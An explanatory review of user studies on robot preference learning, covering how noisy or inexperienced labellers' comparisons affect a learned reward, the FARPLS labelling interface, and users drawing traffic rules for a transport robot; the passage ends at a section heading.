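# User studies of robot preference learning: how noisy answers and inexperience affect the learned reward

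## How a robot learns a reward from comparisons, and how answers go wrong

Preference-based reward learning methods are used to find out what a person wants from a robot by asking them to choose between possible movements. They are useful when people can recognise what they want more easily than they can write it down. For example, someone who has never programmed can watch two short videos of a robot arm carrying coffee across a table and pick the better one. A program turns these choices into a numerical rule for scoring movements, and the robot then looks for the movement with the highest score.

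The coffee task comes from *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), which used it with both simulated and real people. The arm has to carry a cup past a laptop and a person. Four things matter: how upright the cup stays, how high it travels above the table, how far it is from the laptop, and how far it is from the person. An apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker are also in the scene but should make no difference.

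One complete movement of the robot is a trajectory. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory, such as its distance from the person added up over every point along the way. If φ stands for the list of feature values and w for a matching list of weights, the usual reward function is a weighted sum:

R = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

A large positive weight on distance from the person makes wide detours score well, and a weight of zero on the apple means the apple doesn't affect the score. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* that an expert normally picks the features in advance. The robot then only has to learn the weights, and its only evidence about them is a series of comparisons in which a labeller sees two trajectories and says which is better.

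The weighted sum is convenient but restrictive. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) replaced it with a Gaussian process, a flexible curve-fitting method, which they fitted from comparisons alone. A Gaussian process can represent a reward that rises and then falls as a feature grows. Merker and colleagues still used the weighted sum in 2026.

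### From an answer to a belief

If people never make mistakes, choosing trajectory A over trajectory B means that the weights w satisfy w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) ≥ 0. Wilde and colleagues describe error-free learning as keeping only the weights that satisfy the inequality from every choice. This fails if a labeller contradicts themselves even once, because picking A over B and later B over A leaves only the weights that score the two trajectories exactly equal.

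The standard repair is the Bradley-Terry model, under which a person picks the better trajectory more reliably the larger the difference in reward. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, write it with a rationality parameter β. With two trajectories it comes to

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(A) − R(B)])).

When β = 0, the person is guessing and chooses each trajectory with probability one half. As β grows without limit, the probability of an error approaches zero. The formula depends only on the product of β and the reward, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore usually cap the length of the weight vector at 1 and use β to represent how reliable the answers are.

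The robot's belief is a probability distribution over possible weights. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, update it after each answer by Bayes' rule:

new belief in w ∝ P(answer, if w were the true weights) × old belief in w.

After each answer, the program shifts probability toward the weights that made that answer more likely. Because the weights can take any value, it works with a large sample of candidate weight vectors. The program also uses these probabilities to help choose the next comparison, commonly by information gain, which favours the question whose answer is expected to reduce uncertainty most.

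An example with invented numbers shows how much the learned reward depends on β. Suppose the robot uses two features of the coffee task, distance from the person and distance from the laptop. Trajectory A scores 3 on the first and 1 on the second, and trajectory B scores 1 and 3. The robot considers two candidate rewards, one with weights (1, 0), where only distance from the person matters, and one with weights (0, 1), where only distance from the laptop matters. The first gives A a reward 2 higher than B, and the second gives B a reward 2 higher than A. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each. It asks the person three times which trajectory they prefer, and the answers are A, A, B.

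| Assumed reliability | Belief in "person" after A | After A, A | After A, A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| No errors possible | 1 | 1 | both candidates rejected |

With β = 1, each candidate reward gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.88 and the other answer 0.12. After the answers A, A and B, the B cancels one of the A's, so the robot's belief is the same as it would be after a single A. With β = 0.25 the answers cancel in the same way, but each one shifts the belief less. A robot that assumes people never make errors is certain after the first answer and has ruled out every candidate after the third.

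Setting β too high does more damage than setting it too low. Suppose the person candidate is the true one and the labeller gives only one answer, a mistaken B. Belief in the true candidate falls to 0.38 at β = 0.25, to 0.12 at β = 1, and to about 0.0003 at β = 4. Ghosal and colleagues proved that, in general, the likelihood of the true reward after a mistaken choice shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person makes no mistakes, no reward explains the answers better than the true one at any β, and a low value only reduces confidence. Their simulations in small grid worlds agreed, and they advise erring on the low side. Much of the earlier work had fixed β at 1 or picked a number by rule of thumb.

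### Four causes of a bad answer

β is one number, and it has to absorb everything that can go wrong between a person's wish and the answer on the screen. At least four different things can.

A labeller may slip, picking the wrong trajectory despite knowing which one they want, because they are rushed or distracted. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, had 12 people compare 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving cans, then interviewed them. Three reported boredom and mental exhaustion, and one called the work "incredibly tedious". Boredom plausibly leads to slips, but the interviews establish only the boredom.

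When two options are nearly tied, neither answer is really a mistake. Bıyık and colleagues imagine an autonomous car that has narrowed its owner's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 miles per hour. To halve that range, the car asks whether 24.9 or 25.1 would be better, which no human can tell. The Bradley-Terry model handles this case well, since it gives each answer a probability near one half when the difference in reward is near zero. One remedy is to offer a third answer, "About Equal", and add a parameter for the smallest difference that people can perceive. With the value that Bıyık and colleagues used in their experiments, the model predicts that people comparing two trajectories of identical reward would answer "About Equal" 46% of the time and choose each trajectory 27% of the time.

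A missed detail is worse, because the gap in reward may be large. One participant in Lyu and colleagues' study did not notice a minor collision between a can and the table, even when reviewing a recording of the session. Participants also said they would care about contact force and power use if they knew them, but a video shows neither. Merker and colleagues model missed details with a separate β for every feature, so a feature with β = 0 drops out of the formula. Their earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), applied the same idea to demonstrations, where a person shows the robot the movement instead of choosing one.

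In the coffee example, a labeller with weights of 0.8 on the person and 0.6 on the laptop gives A a reward of 3.0 and B a reward of 2.6, and at β = 1 picks A about 60% of the time. If the labeller overlooks the distance to the person, only the laptop counts, and A's share drops to 23%. Asking more questions of the same sort will not help, because the errors are all in the same direction.

The last cause is a stable preference that the features do not capture. Wilde and colleagues note that people can look noisy because they consider additional or slightly different features, or because their preferences do not fit a weighted sum. One participant in Lyu and colleagues' study, for example, preferred a can to end up lying flat. If a robot's features leave out the can's orientation, no weights can explain such answers, and the program will either treat them as noise or attribute them to a measured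 feature that varies with orientation. The labeller's answers are still truthful and consistent. A flexible reward model such as a Gaussian process helps when the right features combine in a way that a weighted sum cannot represent, but it cannot recover a property that nobody measures.

A low β makes the robot cautious about all four causes of wrong answers, but they still need to be separated because the belief update multiplies the answers together as though each were independent evidence. Slips and near-ties are close to independent. An oversight or a missing feature can produce the same wrong answer three times in a row, and a low β then only slows the loss of belief in the true reward. After three answers of B, belief in the true "person" candidate is 0.002 at β = 1 and 0.18 at β = 0.25. Ghosal and colleagues found a similar limit in simulations with systematically biased demonstrators.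 Fitting β to the data helped with short-sighted demonstrators but made no difference for those who were too optimistic about how events would turn out.

The causes also differ in how they affect repeat consistency, the share of repeated comparisons that a person answers the same way as before. Slips and near-ties lower it, while a missed detail or an unmeasured preference can leave it at 100%. Even a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with β = 1 and a gap of 2, repeats an earlier answer only 79% of the time. Checking answers against a known reward catches every kind of label error, but the number of errors doesn't show what caused them.

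### Inexperienced with what?

Studies often describe their participants as novices, but novices can be inexperienced in different ways. A barista who has never used a robot knows a lot about carrying coffee. A robotics student may know the robot arm well but have no opinion on how close a hot cup should pass to someone's elbow. Either may also be new to the screen that shows the questions.

Questionnaires show that different kinds of relevant experience are only loosely related. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks* (2025), where people taught a robot by demonstration, 14 of the 16 participants had never used that teaching method but only 9 had never interacted with a robot, so at least 5 had interacted with a robot but never taught one this way. On a scale from 0 to 5, the 14 participants analysed in *BlenDAgger* (2026) rated their experience at 1.3 on average for robotics and 0.5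 for controlling a robot arm. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) has separate survey questions on robotics, machine learning and past contact with robots. Lyu and colleagues asked about familiarity with robotics and with data-labelling systems, and their participants averaged 1.9 out of 5 on both.

Inexperience with the interface affects demonstrations most. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) recruited 40 passers-by, turned away anyone familiar with robots, and allowed up to three minutes of practice with a game controller before a single attempt. This screening ensured that participants were new to robots, but it didn't control for skill with a game controller. In one of Bıyık and colleagues' studies, several of the 15 participants complained about steering the arm from a keyboard, though six of them had worked in robotics. Comparisons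 remove most of this difficulty. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made their demonstration controls slippery, and their seven participants still answered comparisons almost without error. Comparisons can still confuse people, though. One of Bıyık and colleagues' participants struggled to understand what a comparison question was about, and Wilde and colleagues began their online study with a two-question quiz to check that people understood the screen.

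People who are inexperienced with the task change their criteria as they answer. One participant in Lyu and colleagues' study at first treated a knocked-over can as a serious failure because he thought the robot could not pick it up again. He cared less after he saw the robot push a can over and grab it. His early and late answers follow different weights, but the belief update treats all of them as evidence for one fixed set. Eight of the twelve participants knew too little about what the robot could do to settle on criteria that covered every new situation.

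Novices can also improve, at least at teaching by demonstration. Those who received guidance in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024) taught 79% better on the skills they had practised and 64% better on others, and they kept the improvement over time. The experiment involved no comparisons, so it doesn't show whether labellers improve in the same way.

### Judging a learned reward

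Researchers score the result in four main ways, and a reward can do well on one and badly on another.

Cosine similarity compares the learned weights ŵ with the true weights w:

cosine similarity = (ŵ · w) / (‖ŵ‖ ‖w‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when the learned and true weights point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. It covers every situation at once, but it is a poor guide to what the robot will do. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, stress that many different weights lead to the same behaviour, so an error in the weights may not change what the robot does. If the true weights in the coffee example are (1, 0), learned weights of (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and still pick the right trajectory, A. Learned weights of (0.6, 0.8) have a slightly lower similarity,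 0.6, but pick B.

Relative reward measures the behaviour that the learned weights produce. It takes the best trajectory under those weights, scores it by the true weights, and divides by the best true score available. In the example it is 1 for the first set of learned weights and 0.33 for the second. In a driving simulation by Wilde and colleagues, relative reward had reached 0.97 after 20 comparisons chosen by information gain, while cosine similarity had reached only 0.77. However, a relative reward holds only for the scenes tested. If the example also included a trajectory that scores 2 on distance from the person and 4 on distance from the laptop, that trajectory would score best under the harmless-looking weights (0.8, 0.6), giving a relative reward of 0.67.

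Bıyık and colleagues saw the same weakness on a physical arm whose reward came from demonstrations. The reward put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle, and when the obstacle was moved closer for the test, the arm in several cases did not try to reach its goal. Ellis and colleagues warn that when a robot has to train a control program on the learned reward before it can move, a poor result may come from failed training rather than a bad reward.

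Predicting held-out answers doesn't require knowing the true weights. The researcher sets some comparisons aside, learns from the rest, and computes the probability that the learned belief gives to the held-out answers, usually as a logarithm. Random guessing scores −6.9 on ten two-way questions, and scores closer to zero are better. Wilde and colleagues concede that the number has no direct meaning beyond that, and it is useful mainly for ranking methods. It is also less informative when answers are noisy, because a model that allows for erratic answers is penalized little for wrong predictions. The held-out answers come from the same person, so if that person never notices how close the cup comes to somebody's arm, a reward that ignores the arm will still predict the answers well.

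Another way to test a learned reward is to show people the movement it produces and ask what they think of it. Wilde and colleagues had participants rate, from 1 to 5, whether the best trajectory under their learned reward fitted their preferences. Such ratings come closest to what a robot's buyer would care about, and they capture preferences that the features leave out. But they cover only one or a few movements, and a labeller who missed a detail in the comparisons can miss it again in the final video. Ratings are also less sensitive than held-out answers. In the same study, held-out answers showed a clear difference between two ways of asking questions (p < .001), while the ratings showed no significant difference.

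### Assigned rewards and own preferences

Experimenters can't observe a person's true reward weights, and often the person doesn't know them either. For this reason, Wilde and colleagues concluded in 2021 that cosine similarity and relative reward belong in simulations, where a simulated teacher answers from weights the experimenter chose. Experimenters can use such measures in a study with people by telling participants what to want.

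Merker and colleagues assigned a reward to 12 people in the coffee task in 2026. They gave participants four objectives (keep the cup upright, stay close to the table, stay away from the laptop and from the person) and showed them three trajectories chosen under the intended reward. Each participant then answered ten comparisons in each of two tasks under four conditions, 80 in all. Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could compute a normalized reward. They took the 20 test trajectories that the learned weights ranked highest, averaged their true reward, and scaled it by the range of available rewards. Researchers can identify a particular answer as wrong, or measure how far a learned reward is from its target, only if they assign the reward. Assigning rewards also lets them calibrate β. Ghosal and colleagues had participants answer according to several assigned rewards, fitted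 β to the answers for some of them, and used that β to learn another.

Participants who are assigned an objective have to act as if it were their own. Ghosal and colleagues describe this as having to "incept" a reward into a human's head, and acknowledge that it may be difficult in some settings. Instructions such as "stay away from the laptop" and "stay away from the person" also don't specify how much of one to give up for the other, and Merker and colleagues' participants had to guess from three example trajectories. A label error in such a study may therefore come from inattention or from a sensible reading of a vague instruction. Because the experimenters build the assigned reward from the robot's own features, the design also almost eliminates the fourth cause of bad answers, preferences that no feature captures. Good results under an assigned reward show that people can convey an aim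 they are given, but don't test whether they can convey their own.

Studies of people's own preferences have the opposite strengths. Wilde and colleagues asked 18 people in one experiment and 14 in another how they would like a robot to serve a drink, and had to rely on held-out answers and final ratings. Researchers can use these measures to check whether people are content with the outcome and whether the reward predicts their choices, but not whether the weights are right. When a prediction fails, they also can't determine whether the person answered by mistake or the reward is missing a feature.

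Participants in these studies also received guidance before their first comparison. Wilde and colleagues told them which five factors to pay attention to and had them state a preference on each. Bıyık and colleagues had them rank the features. Both did this to encourage consistent answers, and it probably worked, but it also means that participants had already had to describe what they wanted in terms of the robot's features.

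## First-time labellers comparing videos of a robot arm

In 2024 Lyu and colleagues built FARPLS (Feature-Augmented Robot trajectory Preference Labeling System), a labelling interface for people with little experience of robots. They designed it around the difficulties that 12 interviewees had described, and tested it on 42 other people. The test repeated some comparisons later in the session, so it measures how often new labellers contradict themselves.

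### What the interviewees found hard

In each video, a simulated arm picked up one of six cans from a table and put it in a bin. The 12 interviewees, aged 19 to 28, compared 36 pairs in 15 minutes on average, or about 26 seconds a pair. They then watched a recording of their own session and explained what they had been thinking.

All the interviewees put either safety or efficiency first. Some said they would ignore certain measures that engineers use for robot arms, because they found those measures hard to interpret or unimportant. Lyu and colleagues therefore based their list of 11 features on what the interviewees mentioned, including collisions, path length, smoothness and gripper angle.

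Four participants, including the one who changed his mind about knocked-over cans, could not tell whether a difference in path length was large because they didn't know how much paths varied. Without that knowledge, a labeller's early answers depend partly on which pairs come up first. The interviewees asked to start with pairs that were clearly different.

Six people said they didn't know enough to work out some details. One could not judge power use without knowing which joints consume the most. Many kept asking how many pairs were left, and three wanted to know whether their answers were any good or were improving the robot.

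### Two interfaces, 42 people

On average, the 42 participants rated their familiarity with robotics at 2.0 out of 5 and with labelling systems at 2.2. Both ratings ranged from 1 to 4, so a few were not beginners. Lyu and colleagues split the participants at random into two groups of 21. Each person compared 105 different pairs drawn from 30 trajectories, all of which ended with the can in the bin.

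One group had a plain interface with two videos side by side and a progress bar. The FARPLS group also had buttons that replayed key moments, such as a collision or the release of the can, and charts comparing each trajectory's most unusual feature with the rest of the collection. FARPLS also ordered the pairs, starting with distinct ones, while the plain group saw theirs in random order.

After the first 15 pairs, and then after every 10, both interfaces repeated a randomly chosen earlier pair, for a total of ten repeats per person. Only the FARPLS group saw a message after each repeat, which praised their care if their two answers matched and suggested a rest if they did not.

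| | Plain interface | FARPLS | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat consistency | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.0046 |
| Total labelling time | 1350 s | 1877 s | 0.0017 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 | 0.20 |
| Mental load (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 | 0.44 |

Each group answered 210 repeats, so the averages correspond to about 44 conflicting answers with the plain interface and 23 with FARPLS. The two significant p-values are one-sided, so they count only differences in the observed direction. Doubling them gives two-sided values. The difference in consistency remains significant, with a p-value of about 0.009. The reported drop in boredom, from 4.95 to 4.19 out of 7, is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 level, because its p-value rises from 0.042 to about 0.08. Each group had only 21 people, so the lack of a difference in mental load doesn't establish that the extra information took no effort to use.

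FARPLS users took 39% longer to compare each pair, about 16 seconds instead of 12. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the time users spent looking at the extra information. Looking longer at the videos might have improved consistency even without any charts.

Ten repeats are too few to judge one person's consistency. If everyone's true consistency were 0.79, about one person in seven would score 0.6 or lower by chance. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025), people scored videos of robots moving near humans, and the researchers repeated only five questions. They discarded eight raters for very low consistency but warned that a small change in someone's answers could change their score a lot. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios and gives more weight to consistent people instead of excluding those below a cutoff, but it still relies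 on a small sample from each person.

### From repeat consistency to a slip rate

Repeat consistency counts conflicts between two answers, and either answer could be the slip. To estimate how often a single answer goes wrong, suppose a labeller has a fixed preference on each pair and slips with probability e. The two answers match if both are as intended or if both are slips:

c = (1 − e)² + e², which gives e = (1 − √(2c − 1)) / 2.

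A consistency of 0.79 then means a slip rate of about 12%, and 0.89 means about 6%. This conversion depends on how people slip, and the table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Plain interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Two possible answers, equal slip rate on every pair | 12% | 6% |
| Ties allowed, slips split evenly between the other two answers | 11% | 6% |
| One repeat in five answered from memory | 16% | 7% |
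| All slips fall on pairs where people are guessing | 21% | 11% |

The interface probably allowed ties, because Lyu and colleagues score each preference as 0, 0.5 or 1 when measuring disagreement, and 0.5 would be a tie. Including this third answer changes the formula to c = (1 − e)² + e²/2, but barely changes the estimated rates. However, some conflicts may then be switches between "A is better" and "equal", which are milder than reversals.

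The assumption of an equal slip rate matters more. If people answer most pairs perfectly and guess on the rest, half of the guessed pairs will match on a repeat by luck, so only the other half will show up as conflicts. For two-way answers, 12% and 6% are the lowest average slip rates that fit the data, if slips are independent and preferences don't change.

Labellers probably make more mistakes when the two options are close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They were so inconsistent on pairs where they had first called one answer only "slightly better" that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" judgments. Nearly tied robot videos should be at least as hard to judge as these texts. The higher averages in the last row of the table are also less alarming than they look, because a wrong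 answer about two nearly equal trajectories gives little false information about the person's weights.

People look more reliable than they are when they repeat a remembered answer without judging the videos again, or when they habitually choose one side of the screen. In *Robots in the City* (2026), vision-language models compared images of urban robots and repeated their choice 81–82% of the time when the images stayed in place, but 74–75% when the images changed sides. Lyu and colleagues do not describe swapping the videos when they repeated a question. If they didn't, a person who always clicked left would have scored 100% for consistency.

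Changes of mind have the opposite effect. If the man who stopped worrying about knocked-over cans had seen an early pair again and answered differently, his new answer would have counted as a slip, although both answers were sincere. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sorts such conflicts by likely cause, using people's repeated ratings of chatbot replies. One person rated a reply that just echoed the prompt at 47 and then at 1, which looks like careless reading the first time. Other conflicts looked like opinions made up on the spot. The paper classes only one as instability in a genuine preference. The FARPLS repeats have no such breakdown, so "slip" here covers all these causes.

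Under the Bradley-Terry model, the plain group was as consistent as a labeller with β = 1 who always faces a reward gap of 2. A labeller facing the same gap would need a β of about 1.4 to reach a consistency of 0.89. That is a moderate gain in reliability, and how much it improves the learned reward depends on the learning method.

### Why the FARPLS group was more consistent

The experiment compares two packages, so it can't show which of the changes helped. Lyu and colleagues recommend testing the parts separately. Some features of their design could also explain the result even if people didn't understand the videos any better.

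One possible explanation for the FARPLS users' higher consistency is the order of the pairs, which alone could account for much of the gain. Repeats were drawn from pairs the person had already labelled, so early pairs had more chances to be repeated. The first 15 pairs supplied about 3.5 of each person's ten repeats on average, though they were only a seventh of the total. FARPLS had chosen its opening pairs to be distinct, which may have made them easier to label consistently. In the extreme case where nobody contradicted themselves on those 15 and FARPLS users did no better than the plain group on everything else, their consistency would still have been 0.86.

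The messages could also have raised consistency. Labellers who worked out that they were praised for matching answers had a reason to remember their choices, and remembering makes answers more consistent without improving the first one.

Even if the participants did become more consistent, their answers may not have become more correct. They answered by their own preferences, so there was no reference reward to check their answers against. A labeller who always picks the shorter path is perfectly consistent, even if the resulting robot would annoy them. FARPLS makes such rules easier to follow because it displays feature values. One participant said that he would turn to lower-priority features, such as power use, when his main criteria could not separate two trajectories. He may care about power use, or he may have used it only because it was on the screen.

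People don't always follow a displayed number, though. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared animations that had their total programmed reward printed above them as a reference for ambiguous pairs. In comparisons of the kind the paper illustrates, most labellers still preferred the animation with the lower number, because the other looked clumsy or indirect. This suggests that a displayed number doesn't override strong preferences. The study doesn't show how the number affected people who had no clear preference, and nobody labelled the same animations without it.

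The charts could also make a person's answers inconsistent in a way that repeating questions wouldn't reveal. FARPLS highlights the feature whose value is the most standard deviations from the average, so the highlighted feature changes from pair to pair. A person might prefer A to B on speed, B to C on smoothness and C to A on power. No fixed reward produces that cycle, but the person could still give the same answer each time a pair is repeated, because the same charts would appear with it. Counting cycles would be a useful second check, and the existing data would support it. With 105 random pairs from 30 trajectories, each person in the plain group should have compared all three pairs in about 56 sets of three trajectories.

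### Overlooked features and overconfidence

At the end of the session, Lyu and colleagues went through the 11 features with the 21 people in the plain group and asked which ones they had noticed. Eighteen had missed power use, 14 had missed contact force and 8 had missed orientation, which is the angle between the gripper and the can. Speed, smoothness of speed and grasp position were each missed by seven people, path length and time by six, and distance and smoothness of the path by two. Nobody had missed collisions.

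The average person missed 3.7 of the 11 features, but two of the 11, power use and contact force, aren't visible in the videos. Of the other nine, the average person missed 2.1. These numbers depend on people remembering what they had been looking at after comparing more than a hundred pairs. FARPLS users reported noticing all 11 features, but this is hard to interpret because the interface had presented the features to them.

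Overlooking details is a separate problem from giving conflicting answers, because a labeller who misses the same detail both times can still give the same answer. FARPLS may have reduced both problems, but a higher consistency score is not evidence that labellers overlooked less.

Lyu and colleagues interpret the results as a sign of overconfidence. The plain group was less consistent and admitted that it had missed features, yet its confidence was not significantly lower. The researchers link this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate their performance.

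The evidence for a Dunning-Kruger effect here is thin. Confidence of 4.81 out of 7 and consistency of 79% are on different scales, so we can't tell whether the first is too high for the second. The less consistent group was about half a point less confident, and a study of this size could easily miss a real difference of that kind. A Dunning-Kruger effect would also require the least reliable individuals to overrate themselves most, and the paper compares only group averages. The plain group averaged exactly 4, the neutral point, when asked whether they might be overlooking important details. They seem to have been unsure what they had missed, which is reasonable for people who had not yet seen the list of features.

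There is better evidence from text comparisons that people monitor their own answers badly. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers secretly swapped annotators' choices between texts, and the annotators did not notice. Repeating a question is therefore a better way to check a labeller's answer than asking how confident they are, even if labellers aren't systematically overconfident.

Lyu and colleagues suggest training as one remedy. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) presents an interface in which people practise scoring a robot's actions and see the ideal score as a blue bar. The interface works from a known ideal, so it can teach someone to express an assigned reward, but it has no ideal score to show for a personal preference, such as how close someone wants a robot to come to their elbow.

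### Fatigue during a session

Three interviewees found comparing 36 pairs of videos boring and mentally exhausting. Participants in the experiment had to compare 115 pairs, counting repeats, in sessions of 90 to 120 minutes, and many FARPLS users still found the number overwhelming. Neither result shows that tired people answered worse.

Both groups answered faster as the session went on. Lyu and colleagues interpret this as learning, as people got used to the task and to their own criteria. Growing impatience would also make people faster. Distinguishing the two requires knowing whether consistency also fell, but the paper reports only each group's average consistency over the whole session. Each group answered 21 repeats at each of ten points, enough to reveal a steep decline in consistency but not a gentle one. The pairs also differed in difficulty, and FARPLS users slowed slightly near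 the end, possibly because their last pairs were harder.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) offers a way to look for fatigue without repeating any questions. It counts how many times in a row each of three people gave the same label when judging the sentiment of texts. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the late ones. Runs of five or more increased mainly for two of the three annotators, in the same batches where agreement fell most steeply. The method would transfer easily to robot videos. If an interface assigns the two trajectories to left and right at random, an attentive labeller's runs should average about two, and a tired person who keeps clicking the same side would have longer runs. But the evidence comes from only three annotators, two of whom produced most of the pattern.

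### Did better labelling produce a better robot?

Lyu and colleagues had too few participants and labels to train a reward model. Later studies of labelling interfaces trained reward models on people's answers, but with different robots and participants.

In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) had 31 people judge how a wheeled robot drove past a person. Everyone answered the same 25 comparisons three times, once in virtual reality, once with video from above and once with video from the viewpoint of the person being passed. Their answers in any two of these interfaces matched only 67–69% of the time.

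Participants never repeated a comparison within the same interface, so some of the disagreement must be ordinary slips. By the formula above, a slip rate of 20% would produce 68% agreement even if the interface made no difference. The direction of the changes suggests that the interface did matter. When answers differed, people tended to choose shorter and straighter paths on a screen than in virtual reality, and sometimes paths closer to the person. De Heuvel and colleagues did not test these differences for significance.

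They then trained a reward and a control program on the answers from each interface. The robot trained on virtual-reality answers kept an average minimum distance of 1.33 m from the person, against 1.20 m for the overhead videos and 1.28 m for the first-person ones. The first-person answers also led to longer routes, 5.4 m instead of 4.9 m. These averages come from 1,000 test runs but only one trained program per interface, and retraining might also change them. The study also can't show which robot behaved correctly. Participants felt more confident in virtual reality, but as in FARPLS, that doesn't show their answers were better.

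In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to teach a simulated one-legged robot a known target behaviour, which was to move to the right, with height as a tiebreaker. Participants spent 21 minutes comparing pairs of clips and 21 minutes using an interface that showed all the clips on a map, grouped by similar movement. On the map, they could select two groups of clips and say which was better, and the program turned each choice into several comparisons.

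Participants mislabelled 12.8% of comparisons with plain pairs and 10.8% with groups, judged against the programmed reward. The trained robots scored 648 on average with pairs and 1043 with groups, and the group interface led to the higher score in seven of ten cases. Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim that the difference in scores is statistically significant. Participants also produced 87% more comparisons with groups, which alone could explain the better robots. In a separate test with simulated teachers, the interactive method's lead over plain pairs was no longer significant when both supplied the same number of comparisons.

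All ten participants had at least a year's experience with reinforcement learning, the training method involved, and they still found the group interface more mentally demanding, so novices might do worse with it. The experts' 12.8% is not comparable to the 12% slip rate of the plain group in FARPLS. The experts' figure includes every departure from the programmed reward, even a consistent misreading of the instructions, while the FARPLS figure leaves out any mistake that people make the same way twice.

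*PAWS* (2026) trained on comparisons from ten people who watched a simulated arm press a button and open a door. They all used the same plain interface, which forced them to pick one of the two options, so the results rank learning methods but not interfaces. *CRED* (2026) gave participants instructions that defined a true reward, and measured how closely the learned reward correlated with it. It varied which questions participants answered, but not how the questions were displayed. To test whether keyframes and charts help first-time labellers teach an arm, an experimenter would have to assign a reward, as in *CRED*, and train separately on the answers from each interface, as de Heuvel and colleagues did.

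## Untrained users setting rules for a transport robot

Lyu and colleagues' participants judged movements they had not helped design. People can also start by giving a robot rules, then learn from comparisons how those rules slow it down. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020), in *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, asked 31 people to draw traffic rules for a robot that moves material around an industrial facility. Participants could mark roads, speed limits and areas to avoid, but could not see the resulting trips while they drew. The robot then showed them pairs of paths, typically one that followed their rules and a faster one that broke some, and learned from their choices how much each rule mattered.

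Untrained users may know what they want, such as robots that stay away from pedestrians, without knowing the consequences of asking for it. In an earlier study by the same group, *Assessing user specifications for robot task planning* (Blidaru, Smith and Kulić, 2018), eight students drew roads and no-go zones for a simulated warehouse robot. One student's zones cut the robot off from some of its destinations, but the student didn't notice and rated the result highly. The other seven sets of rules lengthened the robot's trips by about 17% on average. The three students whose rules lengthened trips the least rated their own work 7.3 out of 10 on average, while those whose rules lengthened them more gave themselves 8.8. With so few people, the difference in ratings may be chance. The students may also have been rating how well the rules expressed their wishes rather than how fast the robot could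 drive.

### A rule with a price in seconds

The program divides the facility's map into short stretches, each with a travel time. A rule covers some of these stretches and has a hidden weight, measured in seconds, which is the time saving that would persuade the person to let the robot break it. The cost of a path P is its travel time plus the weights of the rules it breaks:

C(P) = t(P) + w · φ(P).

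φ(P) counts how many stretches of each rule's area the path uses. The formula is the usual weighted sum with the sign reversed, so the robot looks for the lowest cost instead of the highest reward. Unusually, participants create most of the features themselves by drawing them. A road gets two weights, a negative one that rewards driving with the traffic and a positive one that penalizes driving against it.

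Suppose someone has drawn a single area to avoid, and three of the robot's trips could take a shortcut through it. Each shortcut uses one stretch of the area, so its total penalty is its travel time plus w.

| Trip | Around the area | Through the area | If the person accepts the shortcut | If the person refuses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 s | 60 s | w ≤ 30 | w ≥ 30 |
| B | 100 s | 50 s | w ≤ 50 | w ≥ 50 |
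| C | 50 s | 40 s | w ≤ 10 | w ≥ 10 |

At first the program gives the rule a very high weight, so the robot goes around on every trip. If the person accepts the shortcut on trip A, then 60 + w ≤ 90, and the program discards every weight above 30. If the person refuses, it discards every weight below 30. A refusal on A also determines the answer for trip C, because someone who won't allow a shortcut that saves 30 seconds shouldn't allow one that saves 10. An acceptance doesn't determine the answer for C, since w could be 5 or 20.

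Weights of 31 and 49 lead to the same three paths, so no further question about these trips could distinguish them. Wilde and colleagues call such weights equivalent. If all the remaining weights are equivalent, the program stops asking questions early, without needing to find the exact weight.

With many rules, the program must choose which alternative path to show. It looks for the set of weights with the lowest total that fits every answer so far, then plans the best path for those weights. Low weights mean a small penalty for breaking rules, so the new path tends to take shortcuts. If the person has already seen that path, the program tries other weights that fit the answers. It does this for five randomly chosen trips and shows the person the new path with the largest time saving. If the person accepts it, the program compares the next alternative for that trip with this path.

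After the last question, the program switches to the highest total weight that fits the answers, which keeps the robot as close to the drawn rules as possible. After one acceptance on trip A, w would be 30. The robot would then take the shortcut on B, which saves 50 seconds there, but still go around on C.

Refusals are harder to interpret when a shortcut breaks two rules, because they show only that the rules' combined weight exceeds the time saved. Some participants said they had refused a path because it broke both a minor rule and a major one, but would have accepted breaking the minor one alone, which the program had no way to infer.

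### What 31 people did

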